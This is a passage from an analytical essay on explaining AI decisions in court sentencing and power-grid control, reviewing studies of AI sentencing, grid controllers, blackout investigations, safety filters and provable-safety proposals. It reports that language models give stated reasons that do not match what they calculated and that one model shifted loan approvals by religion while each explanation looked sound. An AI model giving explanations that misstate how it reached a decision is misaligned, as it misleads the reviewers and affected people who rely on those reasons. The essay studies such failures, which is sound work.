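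The argument works for addition because the reasons determine the answer. Someone who follows the schoolbook method correctly can only get 95, so it doesn't matter what first suggested that number. Legal reasons usually support a range of answers. Suppose a statute allows two to ten years for burglary, and a well-written opinion could justify either four years or five. The reasons support both sentences, so something else must determine which one is given. Even if every opinion in the experiment on sexual orientation had persuaded Volokh's panel, the average sentences would still have differed.

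Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, rejects AI judges even if they perfectly predict what a good judge would decide. He argues that their output comes from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, while a valid judgment has to rest on legal rationales. The addition example suggests that this account is too simple, because rough size and last digits are properties of numbers, not patterns of syntax. But the example supports his main worry, because the reason the model gave didn't match what it had calculated.

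*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the assumption that only outcomes and justifications matter when a machine replaces a judge. Mystal (2026) raises a more practical objection in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, which is that nobody can examine a proprietary model's reasoning or argue against it on appeal, and that its owner can change it in secret. A lawyer can in fact argue against the written reasons, but if she wins, the model can justify the same sentence with new reasons in seconds.

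The best version of the reply therefore also requires that a higher court be able to review the reasons and that the model apply them the same way in the next case. If a lender's model rejects one applicant because debt payments take up 45 percent of her income, it should reject the next applicant with that ratio too, unless its explanation identifies a relevant difference. Claude Sonnet 4 failed this test on the two loan applications that differed only in religion, though a reviewer who read only one of the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

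For a model, the second condition consists of several requirements, and researchers have measured some of them. *JPO* (2026) tests the most obvious one, that changing a legally decisive fact should change the ruling. Lawyers edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs or the seriousness of an injury, in each of 500 criminal cases. A basic language model changed the cited article, the charge or the sentence in the expected direction in 43 percent of cases. Training it on written legal reasoning raised this to 61 percent, and a further stage of training to 83 percent.

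| Requirement | Closest measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive change in the facts changes the ruling | *JPO*, 500 edited cases | 43 to 83% did |
| A different legal question gets a different answer where the law requires one | Sadhu and colleagues, 12 cases per model | 50 to 67% did |
| An irrelevant fact makes no difference | Arcuschin and colleagues, 2,500 loan applications | Religion shifted approvals by 3.7 points |
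| Rewording the question makes no difference | Sadhu and colleagues, 30 cases per model | 14 to 23% of verdicts changed |

None of these studies checks whether a model that states a reason in one case follows it in the next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar test. A judge, in this case another language model, sees a question and the original model's answer, and predicts how the original model will answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. If the explanation improves the predictions, it contains something that also governs the follow-up answer. Researchers could run this test on pairs of sentencing cases.

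The model must also still be in use when the next case arrives. A court that replaced its model every few months would need to check that each new version followed the grounds the old one had given. Nobody seems to have measured whether new versions do this in sentencing.

Real review on appeal would require the court to save the exact model and prompt and let the defence run them again. If the model's opinion bases four years on two earlier burglaries, the defendant's lawyer could delete the burglaries and see whether the sentence falls, or change the defendant's religion and see whether it stays the same. Eric Loomis had no comparable way to test whether the COMPAS score had lengthened his sentence.

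She would have to run each version many times, because a model's sentences can vary by chance. Suppose the sentences typically vary by six months around their average, and she wants to detect a three-month difference between two versions. By the usual rule of thumb, she needs about $16\times(6/3)^2=64$ runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. She can easily run a model that many times, but she could not test a human judge this way.

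### Building the reasons into the decision

A model can also be trained on good legal reasoning, but it may learn to produce plausible arguments for a given result instead of reasoning its way to one. *JPO* acknowledges this risk in its own training material, because another language model wrote the sample reasoning after seeing the correct judgment. The improvement from 43 to 83 percent suggests that the trained model learned more than that, though the best version still missed about one decisive change in six.

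*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a design that makes the stated reasons part of the decision. A language model translates the facts of a case into a formal description, and a solver, an ordinary program that applies written rules, calculates the sentence from it. A language model then writes the explanation, with instructions to use only the statutes, charges and penalties in the solver's result and not to analyse the case again. The explanation can still differ from the result, but anyone can compare the two line by line. If a separate program calculated a power-grid switching order, an operator could check a language model's description of it in a similar way.

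The translation of the facts is now the opaque step. A lawyer can easily check whether the model entered the right weight of drugs, but it's much harder to check how the model turned a defendant's remorse, or the harm he did to his victim, into something a solver can use. Judges often have the most discretion over these harder facts.

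## What does a grid operator need before acting on a learned controller's advice?

A grid operator works mostly with numbers, whereas a judge may have to weigh things that are hard to quantify, such as remorse. The operator can therefore check a learned controller's advice by simulating the recommended switch before making it. The simulation doesn't cover everything, and it has to finish in the time she has.

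### Line loading and the loss of one element

A power line heats up as it carries more power, so every line has a thermal limit. A line's loading is its flow divided by that limit, $\rho_l=|F_l|/F_l^{\max}$. If the loading stays above 1 for too long, protective equipment disconnects the line. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn, so a local problem can grow into a blackout.

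Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which says that the grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a transformer. Write $\rho_l^{(c)}$ for the loading of line $l$ after element $c$ fails, with $c=0$ for the intact grid. For line loadings, the rule requires

$$\max_{c}\,\max_{l}\ \rho_l^{(c)}\le 1$$

If a forecast shows that the grid will break this rule, the operator can pay power stations to change their output, which is expensive, or rearrange a substation, which costs very little. Inside a substation, lines, generators and customers connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two and reroutes the power.

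Suppose a solar park and a power station each feed 70 megawatts into one substation, and two lines, X and Y, each with a limit of 80 megawatts, carry the power to a city. Line X has less resistance, so it carries twice as much as line Y. If the operator opens the coupler, the solar park can use only line X and the power station only line Y.

| | Coupler closed | Coupler open |
|---|---|---|
| Line X | 93 MW, loading 1.17 | 70 MW, loading 0.88 |
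| Line Y | 47 MW, loading 0.58 | 70 MW, loading 0.88 |
| If line X fails | Line Y carries 140 MW, loading 1.75 | The solar park loses its only connection |

Opening the coupler removes the overload, so a controller that used only present loadings would recommend it. But it also leaves the solar park dependent on a single line. An operator who asks why she should open it needs to know both effects.

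How long an operator has to act on advice depends on when the problem appears. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud in the control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time, but different weather forecasts may point to overloads on different lines. In real time, they know which line is in trouble but have only minutes to act. In one of the study's scenarios, a grid element fails without warning, and the operator gives the software one region to search and less than five minutes to search it. She also has to check again that the weakened grid can survive the next failure.

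### What learned controllers could do by 2026

Engineers want learned controllers because there are so many ways to switch a grid. The usual test grid has only 14 substations and 20 lines, yet Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) count 405 possible actions on it, or 203 without duplicates, in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. A day's plan is a sequence of many such actions.

Much of the research comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition held every year from 2019 to 2023. Each entrant's controller operates a simulated grid and must prevent cascading failures as supply and demand change. An early entry introduced a warning threshold, so that its controller did nothing until the loading on some line got high. Every later solution used such a threshold. In other early entries, the controller simulated the few actions that its neural network ranked highest and took the one with the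 best result.

The winner in 2022 used a method based on AlphaZero, a program for board games, which simulates sequences of future moves before choosing one. Programs built from expert rules and brute-force search, without reinforcement learning, also finished in the top three several times. These results suggest that grid control may not need an opaque model.

Zetto and colleagues tested controllers in episodes of 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes per step. A controller that did nothing lasted 10.5 percent of that time on average. A well-tuned neural network lasted 91.8 percent, and the best AlphaZero version lasted 98.43 percent. The last two figures average the best point in each of four training runs, so a controller chosen without hindsight would probably do a little worse. Real transmission grids are also far larger, with thousands of nodes.

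Controllers that received only the line loadings did about as well as those that received all the inputs, and they learned faster. Their advice may also be easier to examine, since an operator can look at 20 loadings herself. A controller that uses search could also show her the outcomes it simulated, including those of the actions it rejected. A survival rate doesn't tell her what to expect in the situation she faces, because it is an average over thousands of situations.

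### A network copied into a tree with 100 leaves

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (June 2026), Dmitruka and Freivalds tried to turn a learned controller into something an operator could read. They trained a neural network on the 14-substation grid using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of trial-and-error learning. They then ran it and recorded its actions whenever at least one line's loading was above 0.85. Finally, they fitted a decision tree to these records. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each route ends in an answer, called a leaf, and they allowed it up to 100 leaves.

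On new stressed states, the tree picked the network's first choice 78.3 percent of the time and one of its top three choices 99.9 percent of the time. But the network often repeats the same action, which makes it easy to copy. A single leaf, which recommends rearranging substation 8, covers 89.6 percent of the samples. If the test states were spread the same way, the other 99 leaves could contribute at most 10.4 of the 78.3 points, so at least 67.9 would come from that one recommendation.

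Dmitruka and Freivalds then let each controller run the grid for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

| Controller | Lasted one week | Lasted two weeks | Lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Neural network | 72 | 53 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 |

The tree did better than the network it copied, probably in part because the network hadn't finished learning. The network trained for only 200,000 steps and still chose partly at random when it rated several actions about equally, whereas the tree gives the same answer every time. Always taking the action the network rated highest might have narrowed the gap.

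The tree lasted 78 percent of the maximum time on average and its teacher network 64 percent, but a better teacher would have been harder to beat. The best PPO controller that Zetto and colleagues tested lasted 92 percent of a longer episode on a similar grid. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but the tree experiment doesn't show that a small tree can match a well-trained network.

The count of completed episodes also leaves out some dangerous moments. In one episode, the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line's loading more than 20 percent over its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but an operator might not. In another episode, all the controllers failed at about the same time, perhaps because none of the available actions would have helped.

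Dmitruka and Freivalds used permutation importance to find out which inputs mattered. This method scrambles one input at a time and measures how much the results worsen. The network relied mainly on line loadings, and its most important input was the loading of line 11. The tree relied mainly on switch positions, the most important being which busbar one grid element was connected to.

The tree can therefore replace the network but can't explain it. If the utility keeps the network in charge and gives the operator the tree to consult, Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies. The tree would recommend a different action in about one stressed state in five. Even when the two agree, the tree may point the operator to switch positions when the network's choice depended on a heavily loaded line. If the utility runs the tree instead, the path through the tree is the calculation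 that produced the recommendation.

She can also use that route to challenge the tree's advice. The tree's first splits depend on how the switches are set rather than how much power is flowing, so it may give the same advice in electrical conditions that call for different actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds raise this concern themselves. She also needs a calculation of the flows, because the route doesn't show whether rearranging substation 8 will relieve the overloaded line.

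### Naming the measurements behind an action

A utility that keeps its neural network can compute feature attributions for it, just as a court could for a risk score. According to *XRL-LLM* (2026), Zhang and colleagues pioneered this for emergency control in 2022, using Shapley values to show which measurements most influenced a controller's actions. The result was a list of numbers that nobody had checked against a physical simulation.

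*XRL-LLM*, from March 2026, adds a written explanation and a physical check. Its controller keeps voltages within limits on a test network with 33 connection points (buses) by switching two capacitor banks, which raise the voltage nearby, and adjusting two transformers. For each action, the system finds the three inputs with the largest attributions and gives them to the language model GPT-4o-mini, along with the voltages, the voltage limits and a description of the network. The model then describes the situation, justifies the action, predicts its effect and advises the operator on what to watch.

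The evaluation in *XRL-LLM* is weak because GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the explanations, and no operators took part. Over 30 scenarios, it gave its own explanations an average of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for sentences from a fixed template and 2.46 for the bare numbers. The gap was widest for "actionability", meaning whether an operator would know what to do next. *XRL-LLM* supports this grading method with a reported correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, but that figure comes from text summaries, and judging a summary is not much like judging advice in a control room.

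A better test of whether the attributions are faithful starts by changing the electricity demand at a bus the explanation names, so that the bus's voltage moves towards normal. The software then recalculates every voltage in the network and checks whether the controller still chooses the same action. Changing only that bus's voltage would describe a physically impossible network, because the voltages depend on each other.

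Correcting one of the three voltages ranked most important changed the controller's action in an average of 52 percent of tests when demand was light and 81 percent when it was critical. Even the 81 percent may overstate how well the attributions identify important inputs. Changing the demand at one bus also shifts the voltages at others, so the controller may have reacted to one of those. The correction is larger when the voltage starts further from normal, which could itself make the action more likely to change. Repeating the test with randomly chosen buses would show how much of the 81 percent depends on the attributions.

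Like a language model's sentencing opinion, the written part can justify the action without describing what caused it. GPT-4o-mini is prompted to connect the three inputs to the action through a chain of physical causes, but the test doesn't show that the controller followed that chain. An operator should therefore treat the text as a claim about the grid, which she can check.

### Controllers that admit doubt

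An operator could also use a warning about when not to trust the controller. The 2021 competition, whose theme was trust, required controllers to send an alarm in advance when they had low confidence in their actions. Each alarm used up part of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention. Without this budget, a controller could sound the alarm constantly and never miss a failure.

A network trained with PPO already produces a possible measure of doubt, because it gives each action $a$ a probability $p_a$. The entropy

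$$H=-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$$

is 0 if the network is certain of one action and largest if all actions are equally likely. For the 219 actions available to the network that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained, the maximum is $\ln 219\approx5.39$. Training reduced the entropy from about 5.35 to 1.40, roughly what one would get from a choice between four equally likely actions.

If the control room displayed this number with each recommendation, an operator could treat a high value as a reason to look more closely, though it may be harmless if the four actions are equally good. A low value wouldn't guarantee that the recommendation is sound, because a network can be very confident in a situation unlike any in its training data. The distilled tree outputs an action without this number.

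### Several options with a calculation for each

TenneT's control room uses a tool called GridOptions, which takes a different approach. It doesn't tell the operator what to do. It offers her a number of plans for the day and shows what each would do to the grid. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine controllable substations in a part of the Dutch grid where solar parks have multiplied. It works in five steps:

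1. Calculate the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at every time of day, both for the intact grid and after each possible failure. A simplified formula makes this fast enough.
2. Keep the arrangements that stay within the limits for the longest.
3. Combine them into plans for the whole day.
4. Group similar plans and select about 20 to 30 that differ from each other.
5. Recalculate the selected plans with the full physical equations, using the same commercial software that TenneT uses in its operations.

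The permitted arrangements exclude the open coupler from the earlier example, because the tool requires at least two lines or transformers on each busbar.

For the third step, the tool treats a plan as a path through the arrangements $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_T$ and finds the path with the lowest total cost:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{k} w_k\,c_k(\tau_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

The costs $c_k$ cover line loading with and without a failure, how often the operator has to switch, how many couplers are open and how much changes at each switch. The weights $w_k$ set how much each of these counts. Since no single set of weights is right, the tool tries many random sets and gets a different best plan from each. The operator then chooses between safer and simpler plans.

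The operator sees a table with the highest loading in each hour, with and without a failure, next to the number of substations to rearrange and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark high loadings. In one example, leaving all couplers closed would have overloaded the grid for many hours if an element had failed. An alternative plan removed every overload except in one period. The operator can open the details for that period, see which line is affected and decide whether to accept the overload. The table therefore shows a plan's remaining problems along with its benefits. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

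The first version of GridOptions contained no learned model, although people call GridOptions an AI tool. It searches and calculates, and machine learning is listed only as a possible way to speed it up. It is therefore poor evidence about whether operators would accept advice from an opaque neural network. A learned controller could still supply the plans without changing the rest of the design, because the last step checks each plan regardless of its source.

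Operators also need time to get used to a plan before they use it. Viebahn and colleagues found that a new set of plans every day would take too long to calculate and would overload the operators, who have to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly. The first deployed version of the tool therefore used a fixed shortlist. Each day, it only recalculated how those plans would perform. The team could update the shortlist about once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators.

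*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. The research team included TenneT staff. The operators rated their trust at 69.2 out of 100 on average. All eight completed a set of 11 small tasks, four of them without any help. The scores for usability (91.7 out of 100) and workload (0.0) come from only three operators, two of whom the researchers picked because they had done so well in the tasks. The workload score probably reflects a quiet test session more than the workload in a control room during an outage.

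The researchers acknowledge that the test never included a case in which the tool gave poor advice. It therefore can't show whether operators would notice a bad plan, and helping them do so is the main reason for showing them the evidence. Nobody can tell from a rating of 69 whether operators trust the tool too much or too little. A better test would slip in a plan based on a wrong forecast or an outdated map of the grid and count how many operators rejected it.

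Koster and colleagues think operators should also be able to give GridOptions input. At present, the tool only sends information to the operator. In their proposed design, the operator could fix the arrangement of one substation, ask for a new calculation and compare the results. If she wonders why a plan involves substation 3, she could forbid any change there and see which line overloads. That would tell her more than a general description of how the tool works, but the design has not yet been tested.

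### An autopilot that few operators wanted at first

The Swiss grid operator, Swissgrid, went further and let its software act by itself. Its Optimizer buys balancing energy rather than switching lines. Balancing energy is the extra power (or reduction in power) that keeps generation equal to consumption and the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. Slides from Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) describe two parts. A machine-learning model, trained on two years of records, forecasts how far the grid will be out of balance. An economic optimisation then determines how much of three kinds of balancing energy to buy. The slides don't identify the type of forecasting model, so an outsider can't tell how hard it would be to explain.

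The Optimizer began by giving advice in 2024, and the control room hardly used it. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, recounts that the operators had activated balancing energy for decades and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. The tool also took too much of their time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control room and increase the tool's use. The teams then decided at a joint meeting to just try it, and they turned the Optimizer into an autopilot between January and May 2025. Operators now supervise it and regularly check its results.

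Steiner is a communication manager at Swissgrid, so this is the company's version. In it, operators came to accept the tool by using it, and explanations of individual decisions play no part. But interns helped to raise the usage rate, so it isn't good evidence that operators were convinced. Once the software acted automatically, nobody had to convince them each time it did so.

According to Swissgrid, the Optimizer carried out 96 percent of activations by November 2025. Its forecast had an average error of 51 megawatts, compared with 81 for the operators' own, and the projected annual cost had fallen from €256 million to €198 million. In January, Swissgrid (2026) also partly credited the new tool for a 22 percent fall in the use of secondary control energy, which is automatic and expensive, but it stressed the role of better solar forecasts too.

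The Optimizer buys more of the cheaper energy early, based on its forecast. When the forecast is wrong, it has to buy energy in the opposite direction, and these counter-activations rose by about a tenth. An operator who sees the software buy power and then pay to get rid of it might reasonably think it has broken down. She still needs an explanation that the software allows some of these reversals because buying early saves more than the reversals cost.

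Swissgrid can manage with few explanations partly because it quickly learns how good each forecast was, and automatic reserves cover most errors. This also depends on the grid behaving as it did in the training data. In January 2026, new price rules began to reward electricity traders for helping to balance the grid. Swissgrid had warned that traders might respond to an imbalance the Optimizer was already correcting, and together they would overshoot. A model trained on the previous two years couldn't predict this. The company planned to combine it with a second model trained on recent data, and to give operators dashboards, alarms and joint training.

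Early results under the new rules look good. Loser (2026), in *Active Balancing Meeting*, reports that balancing costs fell by up to 75 percent and that the largest imbalance in the first four months of the year fell from 838 megawatts in 2025 to 595 in 2026. But he was describing the effects of the price rules and had not yet excluded other causes, so we can learn little about the Optimizer from these figures.

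### Trying the switch in simulation first

Suppose a learned controller advises an operator to relieve an overload by rearranging substation 8. She can enter the new switch positions into a load-flow program, calculate the line loadings for the intact grid and after each possible failure, and compare them with the loadings if she does nothing. She has a reason to refuse if any line would exceed its limit, and a reason to act if none would and the overload disappears, even though nobody can say why the controller chose substation 8. She can check the alternatives the same way to see whether there was a better option.

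The simulation can share a mistake with the controller. If a faulty sensor reports that line 11 is overloaded, both will probably use the false reading, and the simulation will confirm that the switch solves a problem that doesn't exist. An attribution could help by showing that the advice depends almost entirely on line 11, so the operator knows which measurement to check first. For this purpose, the attribution only has to be right about one input rather than explain the whole decision.

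A simulation also covers only the conditions that the operator enters. A switching action that is safe at noon may cause trouble in the evening, when the solar parks stop producing. Viebahn and colleagues note that day-ahead data usually contain errors, so they want the tool to recheck its plans with real-time data. With five minutes left, the operator may have time to check one action but not ten, so it helps to prepare a shortlist the day before.

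A defendant can't test a sentence this way. His lawyer can run the risk model with different facts, but that only shows how the model responds, whereas the operator can simulate the grid itself using well-understood physics. Nobody has equations for what a particular man will do if the court releases him, and a judge has no limit like the 80 megawatts on line X for deciding how many years are too many.

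## Could anyone explain a blackout caused by a learned controller?

A grid can still black out after an operator has tested a switch in simulation. Tegmark worried that the makers of a learned controller could explain such a blackout only by saying that they had trained the controller and it had worked until then. The power industry expects a much fuller explanation, as shown by the official investigations of the large blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. A learned controller caused neither blackout, but these investigations set the standard that an investigation of a learned controller would have to meet.

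### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at about 14:14, and the control-room staff apparently didn't realise it for almost an hour and a half. This timeline comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms fail |
| 15:05 | A first high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects, at 44 percent of its rated load |
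| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree, at 88 percent |
| 15:39 | Smaller lines in northern Ohio begin to fail |
| 15:41 | A third high-voltage line touches a tree, at 93 percent |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 16:05 | Another high-voltage line disconnects, and the failures start to spread beyond Ohio |
| 16:10 to 16:12 | The grid of the Northeast breaks up into separate islands |

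Programmers later found a timing fault in the alarm software, which let two parts of the program change the same data at once. People often have this kind of answer in mind when they ask why a machine failed. The Task Force listed four causes, none of them a fault in the code: FirstEnergy didn't understand the weaknesses of its system, didn't notice that the system was deteriorating and didn't keep its trees short enough, and the regional organisations overseeing the grid gave it no effective help. The alarms come under the second cause, because FirstEnergy had no backup for them and no procedure for testing them after repairs.

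The investigators calculated that at 15:05, just before the first line disconnected, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. This ruled out any earlier electrical condition as a direct cause. For the first line, the automatic recordings showed a pattern typical of a short circuit through a tree, and where it had happened. A field team went there and found a felled tree with burn marks almost 36 feet up. A tree-trimming crew had seen the second tree contact happen. In case the burn marks were old, the investigators also checked that trees hadn't caused any known lasting outages on these lines since 2001.

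The Task Force's remedies addressed the causes it had found. It wanted patrols on the ground as well as from the air, because inspectors in aircraft had misjudged the trees. It also asked for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties and, as ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports, better training for operators.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

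The Iberian blackout happened much faster, and its cause was high voltage. Power stations can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If a station disconnects, the grid loses this voltage control as well as the station's electricity.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the sequence. Shortly after noon, power swung back and forth across the grid in two separate episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage began to climb. At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The grid lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 more within the next two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage further and made more plants disconnect. By 12:33:24 the last link to the rest of Europe had disconnected, and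 more than 50 million people had no electricity.

A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the Iberian blackout. Its first report, in October 2025, drew on over 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the report gave a detailed sequence of events but no root causes. The panel needed another five months to explain the sequence.

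ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, presents the blackout's interacting causes as a tree. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Staff had to connect voltage-lowering coils by hand, and 42 percent of the coils' capacity was still unconnected at 12:32. Spain also allowed voltages close to the level at which plants disconnect.

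The panel tested some of these causes by changing one condition in a simulation. More reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) cites this result against commentators who had blamed a lack of inertia.

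The explanation still has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it couldn't find out why some plants had disconnected, because their owners had no fault recordings. Some clocks were also too inaccurate to establish the order of events. The panel nevertheless recommended a remedy for each main cause, such as making plants respond to the voltage and switching the coils automatically.

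The industry accepts an explanation of a blackout that includes a documented sequence of events, causes supported by physical evidence or simulation, and a remedy for each cause. The explanation doesn't have to be complete or identify a single broken part.

### Investigating a controller that opened line 12

Suppose a learned controller opens line 12 on a hot afternoon, and ten minutes later the region loses power. Investigators would first need logs of the exact measurements the controller received, its parameters that day and any random numbers it used. If the utility saved all of this, they could rerun the controller and get the same action. They can't rerun a human operator's decision this way. In 2003 a neighbouring utility told a FirstEnergy operator about trouble on a shared line, and he dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. The Task Force had transcripts and interviews, but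 it couldn't put him back in the same situation with one fact changed.

The logs may show the problem, for example a sensor that reported a loading of 1.1 when the line was at half capacity. If they don't, the investigators can replay the event in a simulator. They should first check that the simulation reproduces the real blackout, then run it again with line 12 closed. If the grid survives, opening the line was a cause of the blackout.

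The reliability of a replay depends heavily on the quality of the grid model. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the Spanish cascade on a standard test grid with 39 connection points and publishes the code. This can show how such a cascade works, but not what one particular switch did to the real Spanish grid. The expert panel wants European operators to save a common model of the grid immediately after any major event, which would make replays more reliable.

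The replay links the action to the blackout. To find out what led to the action, investigators can change one input at a time and see whether the controller still opens line 12. This can miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose the controller opens the line if line 11 looks overloaded or if the voltage at substation 8 looks low, and both readings were abnormal. Correcting only one of them changes nothing, so neither appears to have mattered. The investigators would have to change inputs in pairs as well. For 20 line loadings there are 190 pairs, which a computer can test quickly. They should also recalculate the other measurements each time, as *XRL-LLM* did with voltages.

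Running other controllers on the same event shows whether the blackout was avoidable. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) compared three controllers on a small simulated grid after a forced line outage. One lasted 50 of 200 time steps on average, and another lasted all 200. If another controller keeps the grid running, the utility can't claim that the blackout was unavoidable, but this doesn't explain why the utility's own controller failed.

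Finally, the investigators can search the training data for similar situations. Perhaps the controller never practised with line 11 out of service while solar output was falling, which would make its mistake easier to understand. But a grid has so many measurements that almost every state is new in some respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter. A stronger test is to train several controllers with that combination and several without it. If only the first group keeps line 12 closed, the gap in the training data probably contributed to the blackout.

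### Why there is no faulty line to repair

All this could produce a good report by the standards of 2003 and 2025. It might say that the controller opened line 12 because of two misleading readings, that the loss of that line overloaded the others, and that the controller's training hadn't covered the situation. The Task Force would probably also have blamed the utility for letting an inadequately tested controller act without a backup.

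A programmer could point to the instructions that caused the timing fault in FirstEnergy's alarm software, rewrite them and argue that the failure wouldn't recur. A learned controller has no such instructions, only parameters that produce its actions in every situation. Engineers can adjust them until the controller keeps the line closed in the replay, but the adjustment may cause a new mistake in another situation.

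They therefore have to rely on tests. Suppose the retrained controller survives $n$ random variations of the event without a failure. If its true failure rate on such variations is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. With 95 percent confidence, they can conclude only that

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the controller could still fail in one out of a thousand such events. The calculation also assumes that the simulated variations resemble real events, and the next blackout may start in a way nobody has simulated.

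Repairing the alarm code wouldn't have proved Ohio's grid safe either, since the trees would still have been too tall. But it would have permanently removed one known cause of the blackout, which retraining a learned controller doesn't do.

### Blocking actions that break a limit

Engineers can instead try to guarantee that the controller never takes certain actions, whatever its reasons. A safety filter simulates each proposed action before anyone carries it out. In Malik's experiments, it lets an action $a$ through in state $s$ only if

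$$\max_l\ \hat\rho_l(s,a)\le 0.98$$

where $\hat\rho_l$ is the predicted loading of line $l$ one step later. Otherwise the controller does nothing in that step. These are the averages over 20 episodes with a forced outage:

| Controller | Steps survived (of 200) | Peak loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 50 | 1.21 | No filter |
| Plain network with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
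| Two-level controller with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter helped the plain network survive about three times as long. Its lines still reached 114 percent of their limits on average, although Malik says the filter enforces safety however good or bad the network is. This is probably because a filter can only block the controller's own actions. If the outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. In the last row the filter hardly ever intervened, so most of the improvement must come from the two-level design, in which the network proposes general actions and a separate layer checks and executes them.

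On a larger grid with 118 connection points, the plain network survived all 200 steps without any filter, and its peak loading nearly matched the full system's (0.88 compared with 0.87), so the filter had little to prevent. Malik's paper is also a single-author preprint that still contains placeholder text for its figures. According to its appendix, the controllers could only disconnect one line or do nothing, and the paper doesn't report how the grid would have fared with no controller. The results show how a filter works and where it can fall short, but they are weak evidence of how well one would protect a real grid.

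### Asking for a proof before the action

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a stronger guarantee. An AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that its action meets a written specification, and secure hardware would block any action without one. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, and an incorrect proof fails the check however capable the system that produced it. An opaque model could therefore supply the proofs without anyone needing to understand how it works.

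Their longer-term plan mostly removes the neural network from operation. It extends Tegmark's idea of translating what a network has learned into a readable program by adding a proof that the program is correct. In 2023 they thought the two really hard steps were writing such code and proving it correct, and they expected AI to make both much easier. If the plan worked, investigators would have a program to read after a failure.

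Some objections would remain even with better provers. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who years before this proposal doubted that anyone could prove a general AI safe. He thought such a proof would need either an impossible amount of computation or assumptions about physics that might turn out to be wrong. The amount of computation is a less serious problem for a grid controller, which has a limited set of actions and a short list of limits to respect. Wrong assumptions are still a problem because, although the laws of electricity are unlikely to change, a proof also needs correct facts about the particular grid.

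FirstEnergy's records show how those facts can be wrong. The company calculated the emergency limits for many of its lines by assuming that a wind of 6.3 feet per second would cool them. In parts of the Akron area that afternoon, the wind was between 0 and 2 feet per second. The three high-voltage lines that touched trees were loaded to 44, 88 and 93 percent of their ratings. A filter that compared loadings with ratings would not have flagged any of them, and a proof that the loadings stayed below the ratings would have been valid.

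The limits can also be the wrong ones. A filter for line loadings would have missed the danger in Spain, where the problem was voltage. Even a voltage filter might have approved the measures that calmed the swings, since they left the voltage within its permitted range. A proof that assumed plants would stay connected up to the legally required voltage would not have held either, because some disconnected below that voltage.

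If the grid model is right, a guarantee ensures that an action will stay within the stated limits, but it doesn't explain why the controller chose that action over the other permitted ones. If the region loses power anyway, investigators can check the filter and then each assumption behind it, from the sensor readings to the height of the trees. But to find out why the controller chose line 12, they still have to replay the event with different inputs.

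## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A defendant or an operator usually has to judge an explanation just by reading it, whereas investigators can spend months checking an explanation of a blackout against recordings, simulations and burnt trees. Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to explanations, but across those experiments "it helped" can mean at least four different things.

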